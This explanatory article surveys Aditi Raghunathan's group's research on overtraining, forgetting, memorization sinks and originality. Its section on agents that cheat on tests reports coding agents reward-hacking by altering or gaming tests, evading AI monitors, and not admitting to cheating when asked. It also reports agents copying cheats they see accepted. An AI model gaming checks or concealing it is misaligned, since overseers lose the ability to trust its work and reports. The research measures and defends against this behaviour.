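A simplified linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength *s* reduces the loss (the error that training tries to minimise) by *s*², but noise in the parameters then adds *N* × *s*, where *N* depends on the amount of noise. Suppose *N* is 1. A feature of strength 3 reduces the loss by 9 and adds 3, while a feature of strength 0.5 reduces it by 0.25 and adds 0.5, leaving the noisy network with a higher loss than before. Longer pretraining adds weaker and weaker features, so eventually each new one increases the noisy network's loss.

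Tuning the learning rate removes the problem only for some data sets, according to *Don't just train for performance*, a post on the group's website. Smaller fine-tuning steps do less damage, but the harm remains where good results on the new task require large steps. In the 30-million-parameter models, predictions of web text eventually got worse for four of the six fine-tuning tasks shown, even with a tuned learning rate.

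### The learning-rate objection

The strongest objection is that the OLMo-1B checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of data, because developers usually reduce the learning rate during pretraining. Springer and colleagues pointed this out themselves. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, confirm that later checkpoints forget more, but attribute this to the falling learning rate rather than to the number of tokens alone.

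Their argument depends on sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss curves as the parameters change. The loss is like the height of a landscape where each position is one setting of the parameters, and training moves the model toward low ground. At the bottom of a wide, flat valley, a small step in any direction hardly changes the height, but in a narrow valley the same step leads steeply uphill. A high learning rate makes the training steps too large for the model to settle in a narrow valley, so it stays on flatter ground. When the rate falls, the model can move into sharper places, where later fine-tuning does more damage.

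Two of the models Rofin and colleagues examined, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Apertus with 8 billion, kept a constant learning rate for much of pretraining before reducing it. Sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant, then rose steeply when the rate was reduced. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the amount of data alone were responsible, forgetting should have grown steadily. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

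The objection is strongest against the OLMo-1B comparison. In the group's smaller experiments, every model finished pretraining at a learning rate of zero, yet sensitivity still grew with the amount of data, so the final learning rate can't explain the increase. But the learning rate declined during training for all of those models, so the experiments don't show what more data would do without that decline.

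If the objection is right, a constant learning rate should help. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this approach with experiments on models of up to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the compute-optimal amount.

### Flatter minima

Raghunathan's group tested both the learning rate and sharpness in its next paper, the closest it has come to a reply. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation for the damage that fine-tuning does:

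increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance the parameters move)² × curvature in that direction.

Halving the curvature should therefore halve the forgetting, even if fine-tuning moves the parameters just as far.

Their main method is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which other researchers introduced in 2021. At each step, SAM moves the parameters a short distance towards the nearby point where the loss is highest. It measures the slope of the loss there and uses it to update the original parameters. The model therefore tends to settle where the loss is also low at nearby points. Training against adversarial examples solves a similar problem, but the worst-case change is to the input instead of the parameters.

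The study included over 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning experiments on models of 20 to 150 million parameters. The figure of 80% less forgetting comes from a 60-million-parameter model that trained on 192 billion tokens and then learned to write code. At equal loss on the code, the pretraining loss had risen by 0.1 with SAM and by 0.5 with AdamW, the standard optimiser. The benefit was smallest when models were fine-tuned on general instructions, probably because these most resemble the pretraining data.

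SAM's advantage remained when Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss. They made this comparison to check whether SAM helped only by slowing the model's progress, which would have the same effect as stopping pretraining early.

They also found that a higher peak learning rate and a shorter final decline in the rate each reduced forgetting. Spreading the decline over 20% of training gave the best pretrained model, but 5%, the shortest they tried, gave the best balance between learning and forgetting. This fits Rofin and colleagues' argument that the decline causes much of the damage.

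SAM roughly doubles the computation needed for each training step, so the group also tried using it only near the end of training. They took a version of OLMo-2-1B already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the standard optimiser. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version was slightly worse, with an average benchmark score of 42.9 compared with 43.2. It then forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on one mathematics data set, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions. The SAM version also lost 40% less performance when compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

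There was no such gain on music data. One passage in the paper describes all four data sets as successes, but according to the conclusion, forgetting did not improve on the music data.

The explanation is also incomplete. Although SAM reduced the curvature in the directions that fine-tuning took, the approximation usually overestimated the damage, and it became less accurate as pretraining got longer, which is when overtraining matters most.

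### Introducing the target data earlier

A second remedy changes the data instead of the optimiser. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a target subject a model retains after three stages of training. A developer pretrains the model on web text and then trains it on the subject, and a user later fine-tunes it for something else.

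Most of the experiments used models with 135 million parameters and about 10 billion tokens of web text. In one series, the target was music and the user's subject was chemistry. The researchers mixed between none and all of the music data into pretraining, then trained every model on music until it stopped improving. The models were then about equally good at music, but after the chemistry stage, those that had seen more music in pretraining had forgotten less of it.

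The models with early exposure had also seen more music in total, so a second experiment gave every model one pass over the music data and varied only the timing. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the best music results immediately, but moving some of it into pretraining gave better results after the chemistry stage.

The proposed reason is that early exposure lets the model build separate features for the target subject. In the paper's linear model, features that are absent after pretraining can't appear later, so a model that saw no music in pretraining must learn it by adapting features it also uses for other things, and later fine-tuning then overwrites those features. Even a small share of target data in pretraining can create separate features. The proof assumes that later fine-tuning never involves the separate features.

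Early exposure helped in all four combinations of subjects the group tried, and a model with 1 billion parameters showed a similar improvement. At the smaller size, two standard techniques, replay and dropout, added to the benefit. Replay mixes some web text into the second stage, and dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Replay helped less with the target subject in the larger model.

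*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tests more intensive early exposure to specialised data. Christina Baek, the first author, wrote it with Raghunathan, Kolter and others, in collaboration with DatologyAI, a company that curates training data. The team repeated one such data set of 300 million tokens during pretraining, in some cases more than 30 times, and then fine-tuned on the same data. The table compares the resulting 1-billion-parameter models with models trained on the data only in fine-tuning. The last row shows how much of the gap with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model the smaller model closed.

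| | Music | Mathematical proofs | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in loss on the subject | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Reduction in pretraining tokens needed for the same loss | 1.75 times | 1.56 times | 1.40 times |
| Share of the gap to the larger model closed | 81% | 133% | 23% |

The smaller model beat the larger one only on proofs. The gains were smallest for chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text. The models also lost less general knowledge, because they had already learned more of the subject and fine-tuning had to change them less. Pretraining a model costs much more than adapting an existing one, and the researchers estimate that the smaller model would have to process about 1 trillion tokens in use before it became cheaper overall.

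Someone fine-tuning a finished model can't change its pretraining, but can make the move to new data more gradual. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that shifting gradually from the pretraining objective to the fine-tuning one reduced the harm from overtraining. Mixing in some pretraining data throughout fine-tuning also helped.

### Safety behaviour and larger models

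Feng and colleagues list safety-related behaviour among what further fine-tuning can erase, and they cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning quickly weakened or reversed safety training. Their own experiments covered music, chemistry and general instructions, so they don't show whether early exposure would make safety behaviour last longer. The team also didn't test reinforcement learning or training on human preferences. Watts and colleagues leave those methods to future work as well.

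The models are also far smaller than frontier models. The group tested its remedies on models of up to about 1 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, has 405 billion. That Llama model was trained on fewer than 40 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the results on overtraining apply most directly to small models with very long pretraining. Springer and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as developers try to make models smaller and cheaper to run.

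## The present research agenda and public views on AI reliability

Raghunathan set out her current agenda in a talk at Princeton in April 2026. According to the university's notice, she argued that making AI reliable means understanding and controlling how data and training shape a model. Repairs made afterwards fail, in her view, because standard training "entangles all learned information in the same neurons". She also presented ways to predict accuracy from agreement, isolate memorised text and train models to be more original. She ended with the problems of AI agents that work for long periods and take part in high-stakes decisions. Her group began working on one of these problems, agents that cheat on tests, in 2025.

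### Isolating memorised text

Language models often memorise passages that occur many times in their training data, which is a problem if the passages are private or under copyright. One way to remove a passage is to find the neurons that store it and switch them off. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) investigated why this tends to damage the rest of the model.

They trained a small model on 20,000 short, simple stories once each and on 100 other stories 128 times each. In a second version, they attached a random string of tokens to each repeated story. Then they tried two existing methods for finding the responsible neurons. One worked very well with the random strings but struggled to remove the ordinary stories, and both damaged the model more in the version with ordinary stories.

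A model can store a random string separately because the string has little in common with other text. An ordinary story shares its vocabulary and grammar with other text, so the model can memorise it by adjusting features that it needs for all text. Ghosal and colleagues proved, for a simplified network, that standard training never reaches the solution that keeps memorisation separate from these shared features. Training favours small weights, so it reuses features the model already has.

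They first tried the obvious remedy of letting the repeated texts update only a reserved group of neurons and all other texts update only the rest. The main part of the model then learned less, because it got nothing from the repeated texts. Switching off the reserved neurons also did harm, because the other neurons had trained alongside them and had come to depend on their output.

Memorization sinks are a looser arrangement. In the small experiments, all texts share 70% of the neurons in the middle of each layer, and the other 30% form a pool of sinks. A fixed rule uses each text's identifier to pick about three in ten of the sinks, so a text switches on the same set every time it is repeated, and different texts switch on different sets. After training, the researchers switch off the whole pool.

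The method relies on how models learn and forget. Grammar and other general patterns recur in every text, so the shared neurons keep learning them. The exact wording of a story recurs only when the story does, and updates from other texts partly erase it in between. An ordinary model relearns the wording at each repetition, and the memory spreads through the network. A sink is active for fewer other texts, so it forgets less. When the story recurs, the model already predicts it well, so the shared neurons have less to learn from its wording. Each sink is also off most of the time, so the rest of the model is less likely to depend on it.

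With the sinks off, the small model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories, which is close to zero in an ordinary model, rose to roughly 66% of the loss in a model that had not memorised them. Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on mostly web text, with some repeated stories. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. These models also predicted new stories about as well as, or better than, models that had seen each story only once, so they kept the benefit of repetition.

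This is an early proof of concept. The larger model was trained on 2 billion tokens, little more than one per parameter, whereas the usual compute-optimal estimate is 20. The method also requires a record of which texts are copies of each other. It tolerated inconsistent identifiers in 10% of cases but worked much less well at 50%. Nobody has yet checked whether an attacker could still extract the memorised text. Princeton's notice credits an application of the method with "the first natively unlearnable language models", a claim the 2025 experiments alone can't support.

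The wider claim that later repairs fail also seems too strong, because the evidence for it here comes from two methods of removing memorised text. Raghunathan's own 2022 remedy, which trains a new head before fine-tuning the other layers, makes models more accurate on unfamiliar data without changing pretraining.

### Small tests of originality

Originality is hard to measure in real work. Judges disagree about what is creative, and if a model has trained on most of the internet, it is hard to tell whether an idea was already in its training data. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML 2025, used small artificial tasks instead. Vaishnavh Nagarajan works at Google Research.

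One task imitates a pun such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it first, because it connects shoes with spies. In the artificial version, each training example names two children and then their common parent, all from a family network that the model never sees as a whole. The model has to produce new examples of the same kind. In a second task, the model has to name three points in a network that are all linked to each other. In the other two, it writes a shuffled list of links that would form a circle or a line when put in order.

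The score is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from each other. If a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are invalid, 300 are copies of training examples and 100 repeat other outputs, it scores 40%.

Language models normally learn by predicting each token from the correct tokens before it. In the family task, both children come before the parent, so the model can predict the parent by looking up what the children have in common. It learns this shortcut quickly, and after that nothing in the training teaches it to choose the parent first. It then has to learn directly which children go together. With 10 parents who have 100 children each, there are about 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings but only 1,000 links between parent and child. A model that plans ahead needs to learn only the links, so it needs far less data than one that doesn't.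 In these experiments, the model that didn't plan mostly repeated its training examples.

Nagarajan and colleagues compared this with two kinds of training in which the model predicts several tokens together. Teacherless training hides the correct answer, so the model must predict all of it at once. Diffusion models start from a fully masked text and fill it in over several steps. Adding teacherless training to Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, raised its score nearly fivefold on the family and triangle tasks. A diffusion model with 90 million parameters scored up to five times as high as an ordinary model of similar size. Teacherless training had little or no effect on models that small.

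The "dice" in the title refer to a change in where the randomness comes from. A language model usually produces varied output by drawing each token at random from the likely candidates. Nagarajan and colleagues instead put a meaningless string of random characters, called a seed, in front of each training example, then gave the trained model new seeds. The outputs varied even when the model always chose the most likely token. Without seeds, the Gemma model showed almost no originality by this measure, even with random draws. Seeds may help by letting the model settle on one idea at the start instead of keeping many open at every token, but the researchers write that they don't understand why arbitrary seeds work. In some of the small-model tests, seeds did better than random draws only because the software limited those draws to the 50 most likely tokens. Seeds didn't help diffusion models.

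The implications for large models are less clear. In the one realistic test, summarizing news, multi-token training made the larger GPT-2 models' summaries slightly more varied at equal quality on one data set, but not consistently on another. Raghunathan's group defends simplified settings as a method, and the resources listed with her September 2025 podcast interview include an invited talk called *Beyond benchmarks: the case for spherical cows in LLM research*. (The spherical cow is a physicists' joke about drastic simplification.) Nagarajan and colleagues go further and write that failure on a minimal task guarantees failure on more complex ones.

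AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026 make that guarantee hard to accept. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, briefly mentions a proof obtained through Anthropic's Claude and written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, but leaves the discussion to a later post. A model that starts from next-token prediction, as large language models do, can therefore contribute to original work of the highest order. The April talk's argument that tasks such as scientific discovery require going beyond next-token prediction therefore also looks weaker.

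The experiments are compatible with the proof. They showed that next-token training needs more data, and the researchers expected its disadvantage to shrink as the data grew. The experiments left out reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and extra computing time, although the researchers doubted that a model could search a large space of ideas by spelling out each candidate. Mathematics may suit that kind of search unusually well, because a proof checker can reject every wrong attempt and one success is enough. The score in the experiments depends on variety across many separate answers, and the proof is not evidence about that variety. A user who asks a model for fifty different research ideas may still get the same few repeatedly.

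### Agents that cheat on tests

AI agents that write code usually have to pass automatic tests, and some reward-hack, meaning that they cheat to pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) devised a way to measure how often this happens. They took tasks from two coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, the altered test might require it to reject 7. They told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

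GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set of realistic software repairs and 54% in another, but on only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with a single altered answer. On puzzles with openly contradictory tests, it cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. Some of what the benchmark counts as cheating is therefore probably a model's guess about what the user wants. Strict instructions helped less on the harder software repairs, and GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the second set even with them.

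Letting agents flag a task for a human and stop worked better there. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also made the agents worse at tasks that could be solved without cheating. AI monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the repairs.

Cheating rates in late 2026 vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports results from the same test of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures can't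 be compared directly with the 2025 ones, which come from tasks that no agent could complete honestly.

Zhong and colleagues had noticed that more capable models generally cheated more, but later evidence doesn't support that as a rule. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least sometimes, with no clear link to capability. AISI attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them. It also found that models often didn't admit to cheating when asked.

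If agents cheat and don't reliably report it, the tests have to be harder to cheat. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, began by telling three leading models to look for ways to pass 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks without doing the work. The models could not see the code that checks the answers, yet they succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Because the models were told to cheat, the 16% measures how weak the tests are, not how often agents would cheat unprompted.

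The repair uses three AI agents in turn. A hacker tries to pass the check dishonestly, a fixer changes the check to block whatever worked, and a solver does the task honestly to confirm that the new check still accepts real solutions. This repeats until the hacker finds no new way to cheat or the process reaches its limit. The hacker can read the checking code, which agents normally can't. Fixers working on different tasks share their repairs.

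Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, made all the repairs. The researchers then attacked the repaired checks with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not see the code. KernelBench tasks involve writing fast programs for graphics processors, and Terminal Bench tasks are done at a computer's command line. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed.

| | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
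|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks based on published exploits | 62 | 0 | 50 | 39 |
| Attacks the model devised itself | 76 | 0 | 39 | 17 |
| Honest attempts | 98 | 98 | 76 | 65 |

The table's 98% for KernelBench comes after an extra round of repair. For speed, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single reference solution, which didn't use the standard way of submitting a program, so nobody noticed when the fixers blocked it. The finished check then rejected every honest solution. All the KernelBench figures are for one task, although the 100 tasks in the set share the same checking code.

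Even with stricter checks, the stronger model cheated its way past them on 30% of the 77 Terminal Bench tasks when given three tries at each, down from 56%. The stricter checks also rejected more of the honest solutions, so the paper's conclusion that the process preserved solver performance is too favorable. Some tasks cannot be fixed this way because honest and dishonest attempts leave identical traces in the test environment.

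Even a rate of 0% means only that the attacks tried so far have failed. A certificate like those Raghunathan developed in her doctorate would need a mathematical definition of what to rule out, and nobody has one for "passing without doing the work". Zhong and colleagues accept that their method can't block attacks its hacker doesn't find.

There is still a good case for blocking cheats in advance. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, so catching one afterwards may be too late to stop others from copying it.

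### Interviews and public views

In Schmidt Sciences' undated *Community Perspective* interview, Raghunathan distinguishes robustness from reliability. She defines robustness as good performance on data that differs from the training data. Her examples include stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, typos that get abusive text past a filter, and chatbots that answer differently when someone rephrases a question. Reliability, in her usage, also covers factual accuracy, bias and toxic content. She adds that the distinctions are blurry and the technical questions overlap.

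In the same interview she calls the effect of fine-tuning both a feature and a bug. Developers need it to correct a model, but it can also cause catastrophic forgetting. She points out that people also learn in sequence and still remember skills from childhood. Her long-term aim is a model that keeps adapting through feedback.

She returned to this in Schmidt Sciences' 2025 profile *When AI Leaves the Lab, What Can We Trust?* She says that models do impressive things but also find and exploit shortcuts, and that "we do not have a very good way of actually updating these models". The profile draws on her group's finding about instruction fine-tuning to suggest that developers could track whether a model still follows the user's documents when they contradict its memory, and treat a steady decline as an early warning even if benchmark scores are rising.

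She discussed the work on memorization sinks, originality and overtraining in The TWIML AI Podcast's *Is It Time to Rethink LLM Pre-Training?* (2025). Automatically extracted passages from the episode don't label the speakers, but two of them closely fit her published arguments. In one, the speaker argues that a developer can do well on a benchmark by collecting similar data and spending enough on computing, but that this doesn't show the model can do the task when it is tested slightly differently. In the other, the speaker argues that safety guardrails are brittle because researchers don't understand the systems well enough to build better ones.

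In July 2025 Raghunathan also joined Anca Dragan, David Duvenaud and Siva Reddy on a panel about how reasoning models and goal-directed behaviour affect AI safety. The Center for AI Safety hosted it at the ICML conference. ICML's entry for the event, *AI Safety Social*, lists the topic and speakers but not what they said. None of these interviews, profiles and event notices records her views on catastrophic risk or regulation.
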